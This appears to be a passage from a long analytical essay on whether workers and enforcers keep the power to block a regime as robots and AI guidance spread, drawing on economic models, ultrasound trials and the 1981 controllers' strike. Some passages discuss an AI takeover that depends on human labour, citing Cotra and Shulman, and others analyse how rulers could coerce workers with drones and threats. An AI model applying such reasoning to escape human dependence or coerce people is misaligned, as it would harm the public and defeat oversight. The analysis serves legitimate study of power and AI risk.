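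In their second calculation, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times as much, and if AI also makes it twice as productive as the average worker, its work is worth $240,000 a year. At a construction cost of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. However, that cost assumes that the maker can use existing factory space and spread the price of that space over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots is to double every year, new factories have to pay for themselves within a year, and building them quickly adds to the cost. These extra costs lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years. If half the cost of a robot currently goes on human desk work that AI could do for almost nothing, the doubling time halves. Davidson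 and Hadshar put less weight on this method than on their first.

Both calculations assume a robot that can do whatever a labourer does and keep doing it, which nobody has yet built. Lee's objection about breakdowns applies directly to the second. If each robot spent two thirds of its time waiting for repairs, it would earn $80,000 a year and take 15 months to pay for itself, not counting the cost of new factories or technicians' wages. Actual growth has also been slower, with the world's stock of robots most recently taking six years to double. The number of humanoids is growing much faster, but Epoch AI's *how fast could robot production scale up* cautions that it is rising from a tiny base, and that most buyers want them for research or marketing because they can do little useful work.

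A doubling time of one year is also consistent with Lee's estimate that it will take 10 to 20 years to go from the first fully capable prototype to mass use. Going from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes just over 13 doublings, or about 13 years at that rate. The estimates differ on acceleration. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, because costs fall as producers gain experience. If it doubles after every three, the same expansion takes less than six years.

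The early stages of this growth would be the slowest and would rely most on people. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that humans would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots. Davidson and Hadshar likewise expect a first stage in which AI directs human workers. The people who make robots would therefore have more leverage then than at any later time.

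### Binder's model of an automated economy

A robot factory cannot double its output unless the steelworks and power stations that supply it grow too. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, accounts for this in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The analysis uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others, and companion tables that list each industry's buildings and equipment. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

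The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. An invented economy with two industries, machinery and electricity, shows the idea. Say that producing $1 of machinery a year takes $1 of machines and $0.10 of electricity, and that producing $1 of electricity a year takes $3 of machines. Every dollar of yearly machinery output then requires $1.30 of machines in all, $1 to make the machinery and $0.30 to make the power. If nothing wears out and all new machines go into expansion, the stock of machines grows at a rate of

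1 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 0.77 a year

and doubles in about 11 months. Now suppose that replacing the human workers takes a further $0.10 of robots and computers. The economy then needs $1.40 of machines, and the doubling time rises by less than a month. This is why the price of robots matters so little in Binder's results. They are a small part of everything that has to be built, and even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not change the growth rate much.

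Binder finds that a fully automated economy with all 402 industries and the production methods of 2017 could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If it replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of what it makes, and because extra factories are useless without extra workers. Binder considers his estimate conservative because it assumes no new technology.

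Binder assumes that AI can do all human desk work, and he argues that control of robots would follow. Amputees have farmed and welded using prostheses with two rigid hooks and no sense of touch, and operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. A capable mind can evidently do a great deal with crude hands. That is a fair answer to some of what Lee and Brooks say about dexterity, but not to Lee's point about breakdowns. In Binder's own example, a $30,000 robot replaces a $30-an-hour worker and pays for itself in six weeks, which assumes it works around the clock.

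The yearly doubling also applies to an economy that already consists mostly of machinery, metals, energy and construction. To study the transition to that economy, Binder uses a simpler, 71-sector version of the model that starts from the economy as it is today. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, because it is already large and expensive to expand, and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

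Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers during this transition, and he thinks more people might work in factories while the boom lasts. A regime trying to end its reliance on workers would thus depend more heavily on electricians, builders and machinists for several years. It could avoid this by expanding slowly or not at all, but it would still need the crews who keep the existing equipment running.

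A dictatorship might get through the transition faster than a democracy. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments have a structural advantage in this kind of growth, so that one might lose the race to build advanced AI and still win the industrial race that follows. By Binder's figures, an economy that reinvests only half of its output doubles every 20 months instead of every year or so. One possible advantage is that a ruler who can hold down consumption by force can reinvest more than half, though doing so would also give the population another reason to strike.

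Binder doesn't predict when this will start. He says that current systems are not close to doing all human desk work, that his attempts to automate his own job have failed, and that nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. His model describes a whole industrial economy, but a regime controlling a smaller state would have to import part of what the 402 industries make, and would depend on foreign workers it could not command. The tables also don't show when an industry's output depends on a few hundred people with rare skills.

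### When one task in 20 still needs people

Some tasks may take longer to automate than others, but Binder argues that workers displaced by machines can move to the tasks that are left. If people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of labour. At one doubling a year this takes a little over four years, and he thinks people will probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks by then.

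This is a good reply to the claim that leftover human work prevents rapid growth. In the 20-task economy of the previous section, output stayed at 100 after machines took over 19 tasks, because people still did only 100 units of the twentieth. If everyone who did the other 19 moves to the twentieth and learns to do it as well as the people already doing it, output rises to 2,000.

But this argument applies to a shortage of workers, not to a strike. If everyone doing the twentieth task stops, output still falls to zero, whether there are 50,000 of them or a million. Growth makes a strike more damaging, because there is now 20 times as much output to lose.

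If Binder's reply is right, automation does help a regime in another way, by enlarging the pool of people who could replace strikers. Suppose a million workers are spread evenly over the 20 tasks. Machines displace 950,000 of them, and the 50,000 who do the last task go on strike. The regime can replace every striker if one in 19 of the displaced workers is willing and able to do the job. If it can survive with a tenth of the usual work, it needs only one in 190. Some displaced workers would side with the strikers, but people who have lost their wages to machines have a strong reason to accept any job on offer.

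How useful the pool of replacements is depends on the skill involved. For loading lorries, replacement time might fall to days. If a job takes three years to learn, 950,000 volunteers are no more useful in the first month than 50,000, and the people best able to train them are on strike. The pool also shrinks as the economy grows. In Binder's example, once production has risen 20-fold, all million workers are doing the last task and nobody is left to replace them. A ruler who wants to keep a reserve of strike-breakers therefore has to give up some of the growth.

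### From millions of workers to thousands

The number of people a regime needs may become small enough to manage long before it reaches zero. This is why Cotra wants to know whether AI systems depend on a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. She is concerned about a takeover by AI itself, but the same reasoning applies to a human ruler. In a country with 50 million workers, a regime that needs ten million of them has to keep one in five cooperating. If it needs 1,000, it has to find one in 50,000, and almost any government has that many loyal supporters, though they may not have the right skills.

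Cotra would like someone to track this decline by mapping all of AI production. The map would show how many workers, machines and power plants it takes to sustain an AI population of millions, and which steps people still do, for example in power generation or at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Researchers would also estimate how many people could vanish without affecting the AI systems, and update that number as it changed.

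However, the total number of workers still needed would not show whether any one group could stop the system by refusing to work. Suppose the last 1,000 people belong to 50 trades of 20 people each, and every trade is indispensable. Any one trade could then stop the system, although a regime could easily bribe or imprison 20 people. If all 1,000 instead do similar work and the regime needs only 500 of them, more than half would have to refuse. A useful map would therefore count the people in each trade and show how long the trade takes to learn.

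Without such a count, neither side can be sure how strong its position is. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots are common, people still do odd tasks throughout the chain, and it is unclear how replaceable those people are. Overestimating the machines in that period might lead a ruler to provoke a strike that the regime cannot survive, or keep workers from striking at all.

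## The case that workers become replaceable before they are automated

An electrician has to know what to do and then do it. If AI can supply the knowledge, a regime may be able to hand the physical work to almost anyone. People would still do the job, but the electricians who used to do it could no longer block it by refusing to work. Even if Lee is right that capable robots are decades away, repair crews could lose their leverage within a few years, because guidance from AI makes them quicker to replace without any progress in robotics. Some technicians at Meta report that "smart hands" are already replacing them, though most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

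### Ten times the output from human workers

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought expect an industrial explosion that begins with AI-directed labour, in which people do physical work on step-by-step instructions from an AI that supplies the expertise. Workers would carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. The AI would watch them, advise each one in real time, and use the recordings to reorganise whole factories. Because this requires only better software, they think it will probably come before robot factories and could spread quite quickly, depending on regulation and how readily people adapt.

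They estimate the effect on physical output by multiplying three factors:

2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10

For the first factor, Davidson and Hadshar note that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The second is based on top firms being about three times as productive as the average firm. The third is a guess at the effect of large numbers of desk workers moving into manual jobs. They say they are uncertain about all three estimates. For example, top firms may owe part of their lead to better machines, which advice cannot give to other firms. If AI closes only half of the first two gaps, the total is 1.5 × 2 × 2, or six.

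Their subject is economic growth, but the first factor also affects strikes, because it raises the output of anyone who stays at work. In the earlier power grid example, the repair crews kept their veto as long as more than a third were on strike. If AI doubles what each remaining worker can repair, more than two thirds have to strike. If better organisation then triples that output, more than eight ninths have to.

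Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when capable robots will arrive, but they are much closer on unskilled workers guided by AI. In their debate, Cotra described an AI population that relies on a thousand unskilled people with head-mounted cameras and earpieces instead of specialised chip-plant staff. Lee thought a thousand was far too few, but he accepted the idea and put it a decade or more ahead of capable robots. Combined with his median of 50 years for self-sufficient AI, this loose forecast could mean the 2060s or much sooner. He also said he hoped people would not put up with working this way.

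Tacit knowledge also limits guided labour, because an AI cannot pass on what nobody has recorded. But the cameras that let an AI guide a technician would also record the technician's work, and after a few years an employer might have a fairly complete record of how to do the job. Workers who foresaw a conflict with their ruler would have good reason to refuse the cameras while they still had leverage.

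### Remote experts at chip plants

Engineers tried guided work during the pandemic. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, and in March 2020 travel restrictions kept its experts from flying to customers' plants. Wolff Zatezalo (2020) recounts in *Augmented reality to the rescue during the coronavirus pandemic*, an article for the company, that a task force of more than 100 people set up smartphones and headsets so that experts at home could see what the engineers on site saw. They completed their first full service job this way on 20 March.

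One ASML manager said that the engineers on site might have "good hands" but lack some of the skills for a job, while people elsewhere had "expert eyes" for faults and shortcuts. Another said that procedures leave out much of what engineers learn from experience, and that an expert watching through the headset could pass some of it on during the work. The company also saved time on unexpected faults, because sending someone had taken at least 24 hours.

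But the people on site were already trained engineers, and human specialists guided them. The manager who praised the time savings found the method less useful for complex jobs planned in advance. Another member of the team thought the task force had solved 80 per cent of the problem and that the engineers in the field were solving the rest with their own expertise. ASML's experience is good evidence that a few experts can support many less specialised engineers, which could let a regime get by with the handful of experts who stayed loyal. It is much weaker evidence that a soldier following instructions through an earpiece could service a lithography machine.

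### Trials with beginners

In desk work, AI often helps the weakest workers most. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, cites earlier research in which an AI assistant helped technical support staff solve more problems per hour, with larger gains for the less skilled and less experienced. One explanation is that the AI spreads the best workers' habits, as Davidson and Hadshar expect it to do in manual jobs. The closest controlled trials of physical work cover cooking, first aid, laboratory work and medical scans, but not machine repair.

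The most encouraging result comes from one of the smallest studies. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 12 students to make tea, prepare two snacks and apply a tourniquet. Each student did each task three times, in varying order: once knowing only the goal, once with written steps, and once with a headset through which an AI watched and gave instructions. On first attempts, 70 per cent succeeded with the AI, 29 per cent with written steps and 20 per cent without help. Attempts with the AI took longer, at about 187 seconds compared with 106 without help. The equipment cost about $9,000, and AI fees were a fifth of a cent per session. But there were only 48 first attempts across the three methods, and the researchers had given the system the correct steps in advance, which makes the test similar to fixing a known fault with a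 standard repair but not to fixing an unfamiliar one.

A much larger trial found no clear benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to do laboratory work over eight weeks, using either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent finished the core series of tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group got somewhat further through the individual steps. The researchers estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

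These beginners had to work out for themselves which materials and equipment to use, and had to ask the AI for help through a laptop. In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors noted that 40 per cent of participants never uploaded an image and that many may have been slow to learn how to use the models. The models also date from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best. The trial is therefore weak evidence about an AI that watches through a camera and interrupts when something goes wrong. It does show that giving beginners access to expert knowledge was not enough, since models of that time already beat most specialists in written tests of laboratory troubleshooting.

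Ultrasound is closer to guided manual work, because the software analyses the picture and tells the user how to move the probe. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, describes a study in which eight nurses with no ultrasound experience took a short course and scanned the hearts of 240 patients. Experts judged 98.8 per cent of the scans good enough to answer three basic questions. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, another 240 patients each had one scan from an expert and one from a novice with AI guidance. Five cardiologists assessed the scans without knowing which were the experts', and their assessments of the two groups did not differ significantly on the main measures.

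Results were weaker in rural and remote communities, where staff trained online and spent one day in a laboratory. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* reports usable images for 72 per cent of one set of heart views and 55 per cent of another, among 181 participants. Practice still mattered, as the odds of a good scan were nearly three times as high from a user's eleventh scan onwards.

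Some experiments compared the same people with and without AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users*, AI guidance improved the images taken by the ten doctors with more experience, but not those taken by the 14 novices, who had 20 minutes of teaching. In *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant Window Acquisition*, a study of abdominal scans, AI assistance increased novices' median time from 53 seconds to 85 and did not improve their images. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, another review, cites randomised trials in which novices did work faster or better with AI.

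These comparisons help show how much the software contributed, but the comparison with experts matters more for whether experts have a veto. If a novice can match an expert after a short course and with instructions from a machine, the expert is replaceable, whether the course or the machine made the difference. However, the scans are only a small part of a heart specialist's work, and experts still had to interpret the pictures.

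A regime might also make up for slow substitutes by using more of them. Suppose the power grid's 1,000 repair workers all go on strike, and guided soldiers work at a third of their speed. To keep the backlog from reaching the fatal 200 faults during the 60 days the strikers can hold out, the soldiers have to make two thirds of the usual repairs. That would take 2,000 soldiers, which most armies could supply.

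### The 1981 air traffic controllers' strike

In 1981, American air traffic controllers seemed to be in an unusually strong position. Their work was essential to aviation, mistakes were dangerous, and full qualification took four to five years on average. Their union wanted a $10,000 raise, a four-day week and earlier retirement. *More Than a Labor Dispute*, a history of the strike, puts the estimated cost of these demands at $770 million. The controllers walked out on 3 August, although the law forbade federal employees to strike. Two days later, President Reagan fired everyone who had not returned. *Recovery of the FAA Air Traffic Control Specialist Workforce, 1981-1992* (Broach, 1998) puts the dismissals at about 10,400 out of 17,000 controllers.

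Most flights continued during the strike. Magnuson's *Turbulence in the Tower*, in Time magazine, reported that airlines operated 65 per cent of their scheduled flights on the first day and 83 per cent on the fourth. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employed the controllers, had long prepared for a strike. About 3,000 supervisors and 2,000 non-striking controllers took over the radar screens, and military controllers began learning civilian procedures. Time's *The Skies Grow Friendlier* later counted 5,000 non-strikers and 900 military controllers alongside the supervisors, in a system with roughly half its former staff.

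The FAA managed this partly by reducing the work. It told the 22 largest airports to halve their scheduled flights for at least a month, and controllers at busy airports such as O'Hare in Chicago kept arriving aircraft 20 miles apart instead of the usual five. Supervisors at first worked 12-hour shifts. *Air Traffic Control System*, the National Transportation Safety Board's report on its investigation in August and September, estimated capacity at 75 to 83 per cent of the airlines' pre-strike schedules. The investigators concluded that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedures.

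Rebuilding the workforce took far longer. Speaking for Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), McLure told Congress in *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities* (1986) that the FAA had lifted its last special limits on traffic in December 1983. By then it had restricted flights for more than two years. About half of the trainees failed or withdrew. The table combines McLure's figures with those in GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991).

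| Date | All controllers | Fully qualified controllers |
|---|---|---|
| July 1981 | 16,200 | 13,200 |
| After the dismissals | about 6,700 | 3,400 (McLure) or 5,000 (GAO, 1991) |
| September 1985 | 12,500 | 8,300 |
| September 1990 | 17,200 | 10,800 |

The total for 1990 includes about 2,200 supervisors, whom the FAA had not counted in 1981, so it overstates the recovery. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991) reports that the agency was still about 700 controllers short of its goal in October 1991. Broach dates the end of the recovery to mid-1992, almost 11 years after the strike.

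The controllers had no veto, even though fully replacing them took a decade, because the government needed only a reduced service and had one on the first day. Like ASML's engineers, though, the substitutes already knew most of the job. The strike shows only that a government can survive the loss of a skilled trade if it has supervisors, soldiers and non-strikers with similar training. The failure rate among the FAA's recruits suggests that most beginners could not have filled the gap quickly. If the supervisors had walked out too, the FAA would have needed something like AI guidance, and nobody knows whether that would have been enough.

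Cutting air travel by a fifth also caused the government fairly little trouble. A ruler might have more trouble if the electricity supply fell by a fifth, particularly if the data centres needed the full supply.

### Dangerous, physical and local work

Mistakes reduce the advantage of having many substitutes. If seven repairs out of ten succeed and each failure causes a new fault, ten attempts reduce the backlog by only four. If a job has 20 steps and a guided beginner gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, the whole job goes right only 36 per cent of the time. For someone who gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time, the figure is 90 per cent. A ruler may not care much about injuries to conscripts, but would care about a wrecked transformer that takes years to replace.

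A regime can avoid some mistakes by working more slowly, as the FAA did by spacing aircraft further apart, but risks can still build up. In 1986 a consultant to GAO compared conditions with those in its own 1981 study and concluded that the system was less safe than before the strike. GAO recommended that the FAA restrict traffic again until it had enough qualified staff.

Physical skill is harder to teach through an earpiece than knowledge. Wolff Zatezalo says a headset won't turn anyone into a star American football player but could help someone become a chess master. Many trades need some of both. The rural ultrasound users got noticeably better after ten scans, which a busy clinic might provide in a few days. Working safely at the top of a pole in bad weather probably takes longer to learn, and spoken instructions cannot supply the strength or balance.

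Licences protect workers much less than the training behind them does. Before the strike, air traffic controllers had to spend set periods in each grade before promotion. The government waived this rule, which let new controllers qualify in about half the usual time. A regime could waive any licence, and would then have to wait only as long as new workers needed to learn the job.

Much of what controllers had to learn was local. Broach reports that a fully qualified controller who moved to another tower or approach-control centre had to repeat every relevant stage of training, because the airspace and procedures might differ. Some of the busiest facilities recovered very slowly. In the four years after the strike, the FAA replaced only 57 of the 243 fully qualified controllers it had lost at its New York en route centre. AI could probably shorten this kind of learning where it has good maps,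 maintenance records and recordings of earlier work. It would help much less at an old substation where undocumented repairs have made the drawings wrong.

Guided labour also depends on people who will follow the instructions. Once almost anyone can do a job, a strike by the people who hold it will fail unless most of the potential substitutes also refuse to work. Those substitutes may have no union and no reason to think of themselves as a group. If they did refuse in large numbers, the regime would need other people to force them to work, or to force the skilled workers back, as some past regimes did.

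## The case that only those who apply force hold a veto

A strike works only if the strikers can stay away from work. If the police fetch a repair crew from their homes, a strike planned to last 60 days may end in two. On this view, skilled workers have leverage only while nobody can force them to work, and a regime's enforcers decide whether it survives. Once machines can do the enforcers' job, a ruler could compel everyone else, however hard they are to replace.

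Enforcers reduce how long every other group can hold out, and they easily pass the test for a veto themselves. A regime may be able to manage without them for only hours, while recruiting and training a new police force takes months, so they need to hold out for only a few days. They have this power only as a group, because other soldiers can arrest one who refuses an order alone.

### Who makes the argument

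Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) makes an early version of this case. It starts from the political science theory that leaders stay in office by rewarding the coalition that supports them. A leader who could oppress those people cheaply and reliably would no longer have to reward them. Oppression has always taken a large police force or militia, so leaders would have a serious incentive to automate it.

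Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways human security forces restrain a government. The government cannot do too much harm to its forces or to the part of the population they come from, because the forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others do. The forces can also refuse particular orders, as individuals or as whole organisations. AI would weaken both restraints, and might also let a state predict unrest and suppress it before it puts any pressure on the government. Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders "a crucial check on power".

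Davidson went further in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said human armies are very reluctant to fire on their own civilians, which limits what coup leaders can do when they face mass protests. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that leaders hold back because they cannot know whether soldiers would obey. Machines built to follow instructions would fire if ordered to. Wiblin thought that people who saw resistance as hopeless would have more reason to keep working, and Davidson replied that a million drones might follow individuals around to make sure they did.

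Most of these writers do not claim that force alone would be enough. Forethought expects strikes to fail because machines replace the strikers. *The benevolence of the butcher* calls strikes and revolts pointless against someone with a robot army, but it also assumes AI that can do anything a human worker can. Kulveit and colleagues treat the security forces as one of three things that tie states to their citizens, along with taxes and the legal system. Davidson himself accepts that the country would still stop functioning if a coup leader had automated only the army. The claim that a ruler could compel workers whom machines cannot yet replace therefore rests mainly on his remark about drones, and it depends on how much of an enforcer's job a drone can do.

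### Eight enforcement tasks

Machines are much closer to doing some kinds of enforcement work than others. The last column below is a rough judgement based on what each task requires.

| Task | What it requires | Prospects for automation |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Collecting and sorting recordings, messages and locations | Early, and already well advanced |
| Killing at a distance | Finding a target and hitting it | Early, and already in use in war |
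| Guarding | Watching a boundary and keeping people out | Early for watching, later for dealing with visitors |
| Crowd control | Moving people without killing many of them | Early for threats, late for physical handling |
| Searching buildings | Getting through doors, up stairs and into cupboards | Fairly late |
| Arrest | Catching and restraining someone who resists | Late |
| Detention | Locking people up, feeding them, moving them and treating the sick | Early for locks and cameras, late for handling prisoners |
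| Protecting the ruler | Staying close and judging who may approach | Technically fairly early, but only if the ruler trusts the machines |

AI helps most with surveillance, but surveillance also creates work for other enforcers. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Journal of Democracy, October 2026), Jason Lian, a research fellow at Harvard, argues that AI lets autocrats see far more than before, but they still rely on people to act on what they see, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey.

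The number of people to visit depends on how readily the system flags someone as a risk. As Lian explains in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, a low threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, which can provoke a backlash, while a high threshold misses real threats.

Suppose a city of ten million people contains 10,000 who are organising against the regime. A system that flags 90 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else produces a list of about 109,000 names, only 9,000 of them organisers. If each visit takes two officers half a day, a force of 5,000 needs about 22 days to visit everyone on the list. A stricter system that flags half the organisers and 0.1 per cent of everyone else produces about 15,000 names, which the same force could get through in three days. But it misses 5,000 organisers, and two thirds of the people it flags are innocent. Better software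 would improve these figures, but the regime would still need officers to make the visits.

### Why arrest is harder to automate than killing

A weapon only has to damage its target. It can do this from a distance, and the attacker may not mind if it damages other things too. An arrest requires physical contact with a person who may struggle, hide or lie down, and it fails if the person dies. Robots have difficulty applying exactly the right amount of force, as Cotra and Lee discussed, and this is a major obstacle to using them for arrests. Lee also recalled a warning from Brooks that walking robots can hurt people if they fall over. That would be a serious drawback in a crowded cell if the regime wanted to keep its prisoners alive.

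A regime that still depends on skilled workers wants them alive. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel suggested that conquerors rarely kill a whole population because much of a territory's value lies in its people. The same reasoning applies to a single trade. If a ruler has 1,000 engineers and needs 800, the regime can kill no more than 200 of them without causing the failure it was trying to prevent. Engineers who know this might defy the threat, though each would be risking death on behalf of the rest. Threats against their families do not have this limit, because carrying them out does not reduce the number of engineers.

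Machines may not need to restrain people if the threat of killing is enough. An armed drone could order someone to walk to a police station, and most people would go. Automated killing would then replace much of the work of arrest long before robots had the dexterity to restrain anyone. The threat would fail with people who refused to move and anyone the drone could not find or reach. The regime could send human officers after them, and would need far fewer than if officers had to make every arrest.

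Carl Shulman, the researcher Patel was interviewing, thinks AI could close most of these gaps. Patel had pointed out that insurgents with old rifles defeated the United States in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position in both wars, but failed to suppress violence between individuals partly because of legal, ethical and reputational limits. Billions of smartphones already have cameras and microphones, and AI could study the recordings of every person. Shulman was mainly discussing a takeover by AI itself, but said that human authorities could misuse the same capability.

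Shulman's answer is stronger on how a regime would find people than on how it would use force against them. For the force, he cites a scenario from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* in which everyone has to carry a device that can kill them remotely. But a regime would first have to make millions of people accept the device, which is itself a very large enforcement task.

### Military and police machines in 2026

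In war, machines have been used far more for killing than for any other enforcement task. According to Vision of Humanity's account of the 2026 Global Peace Index, Russia has fielded drones that identify targets without a human operator. In one demonstration, a single operator controlled more than 200 autonomous drones, and swarms can now divide roles among themselves without instructions. *Automating the Kill Chain* reports that robot ground vehicles mostly hold trench lines and carry out ambushes. Both jobs involve waiting in one place and shooting, which is useful experience for guarding a boundary but little help in searching a block of flats.

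Armies have strong reasons to continue developing autonomous weapons. Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, argue that Russia and China want these weapons to make up for shrinking working-age populations and to keep pace with the United States. They add that authoritarian rulers fear their own soldiers, so machines would reduce the danger of a coup. They consider it inevitable that AI will surpass human decision-making in war. They say only decades of failed research costing hundreds of billions of dollars could prove sceptics right, and that this research had barely begun when they wrote.

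How an army organises these weapons also affects who could misuse them. Putting all of a country's drones under one command might make them easier to supervise, but it might also allow a smaller group to take control of a large force. Forethought recommends that no one person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

No binding treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although governments have discussed them in Geneva for more than a decade. The talks are about weapons of war, so even a binding treaty might not restrict which weapons police use.

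Police robots have a much thinner record. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives carried by a remote-controlled robot. In 2023, New York's police began testing a wheeled patrol robot in the Times Square subway station. Human officers accompanied it, and it could not climb stairs and was far from being able to chase or hold a suspect. The city had retired it by early 2024. Both cases are old by the standards of AI, but better software alone would not have enabled the New York robot to climb stairs.

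### How many enforcers a country takes

The host of AXRP remarked in his interview with Davidson that countries are very big and that laws are made and enforced in more than one building. In ordinary times, a state controls its territory with few people. The United States had about 2.4 police officers per 1,000 residents in 2019, and its active-duty armed forces add roughly four more. Kulveit and colleagues note that even basic functions such as keeping order and collecting taxes rely on most people complying voluntarily.

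Controlling a hostile population takes many more police and soldiers than controlling a peaceful one. In 1995, James Quinlivan of the research organisation RAND compared past operations and found that peaceful places had needed between one and four police or soldiers per 1,000 people, while British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland had used about 20. The US Army and Marine Corps' 2006 manual on fighting insurgencies also gave 20 per 1,000 as a commonly cited minimum. At that ratio, holding the United States by force would take almost seven million people, about three times its present police and active-duty military combined.

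The figure of 20 has critics. In 2011 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman examined 171 campaigns against insurgents and found no threshold at which success became likely. Larger forces tended to do somewhat better, but their size was a poor guide to the outcome. The ratio is best read as an indication of scale. It also comes from conflicts in which people were shooting at the occupiers. A population that merely refuses to work might take fewer soldiers to control, or might not respond to soldiers at all.

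Machines could reduce the number of enforcers a ruler needs well before they can do all the work. In a country of 50 million people, a ruler who needs 20 enforcers per 1,000 people needs one million in all. If machines do four fifths of the work, mostly watching, guarding and threatening, the ruler needs only 200,000 people for the rest. The regime could then keep the most loyal fifth of its forces and dismiss the others. Enforcers as a body would lose their veto long before machines could make every arrest, because the ruler only has to replace those who might refuse.

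New weapons can also make enforcers easier to replace with other people. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives the example of Japan's samurai, the most skilled swordsmen in the world, who were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. AI might make trained police similarly replaceable if it let a few willing but inexperienced supporters run a large force of drones.

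Forcing people to work at many scattered sites takes many guards. If a power grid has 3,000 sites where crews regularly work, keeping one guard at each site around the clock takes 12,000 to 15,000 people. Davidson's drones would help most here, since watching a crew and reporting absences requires no physical work.

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that robot soldiers may obey orders that human soldiers would resist, and that states may find it fairly cheap to identify and destroy dissenters. Some critics doubt that machines could hold territory. One commenter replied that the hard part of an occupation is persuading people to accept the government, and that only a dense presence of riflemen and police works. On this account, no number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel the people nearby. Another commenter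 answered that a ruler who wants only minerals and robots does not need those people's acceptance.

Both could be right, but at different times. A ruler might be able to hold the mine by killing or expelling the local population, but not while the ruler still needs local people to repair the pumps. A workers' veto matters during that period. Even the essay predicts that individual hackers and saboteurs will still be able to disrupt large systems after mass protests have become easy to ignore.

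### From soldiers to maintainers

An uncrewed aircraft can still depend on many people. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock, including pilots, mechanics and analysts who watched the video. AI can take over much of the flying and watching, as the demonstration with 200 drones suggests, but the physical work on the ground remains.

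Suppose a regime wants to keep 200 small drones in the air at all times, and each can fly for 30 minutes. That requires 400 launches an hour. If a person spends three minutes changing the battery and checking the drone before each launch, the work occupies 20 people at a time, or about 100 over a full week of shifts. Keeping one operator on duty all week takes only about five people. Automatic charging stations could remove most of the battery work, though someone would have to maintain them.

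The same thing happens on a larger scale if robots replace the million enforcers in the country of 50 million. Only about a fifth of human enforcers are on duty at any moment, so 200,000 robots working day and night could provide the same presence. If each robot needs ten hours of a technician's time for every 100 hours it works, like the unreliable robot in the earlier example, the regime needs about 84,000 full-time technicians. If each runs for 1,000 hours between ten-hour repairs, the regime needs about 8,400. In both cases, the ruler has replaced a million enforcers with far fewer technicians, most of whom will never have to face a crowd.

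Whether these technicians have a veto depends on how fast the machines fail. A regime is weakened as soon as it loses its soldiers, but robots keep working for a while after the last technician has left, and can threaten the technicians during that time. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 armed robots and needs at least 2,000 to stay in control. If 1 per cent of those still working break down each day, the technicians would have to hold out for 160 days before the number fell to 2,000. If 10 per cent break down each day, they would have to hold out for only 16 days. Lee's doubts about the reliability of robots therefore matter here too, because the technicians have more power when the robots break down more often.

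Ancient Athens is a possible precedent. A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* points out that the city's naval power depended on the trireme, a warship that needed skilled rowers. Most rowers came from the middle and lower classes, and the commenter suggests that the need to recruit them may help explain why Athens became a democracy. Others in the discussion offer different military explanations for democracy, so the example is suggestive at best. But rowers are a closer parallel to maintainers than infantry are, because they made a weapon work.

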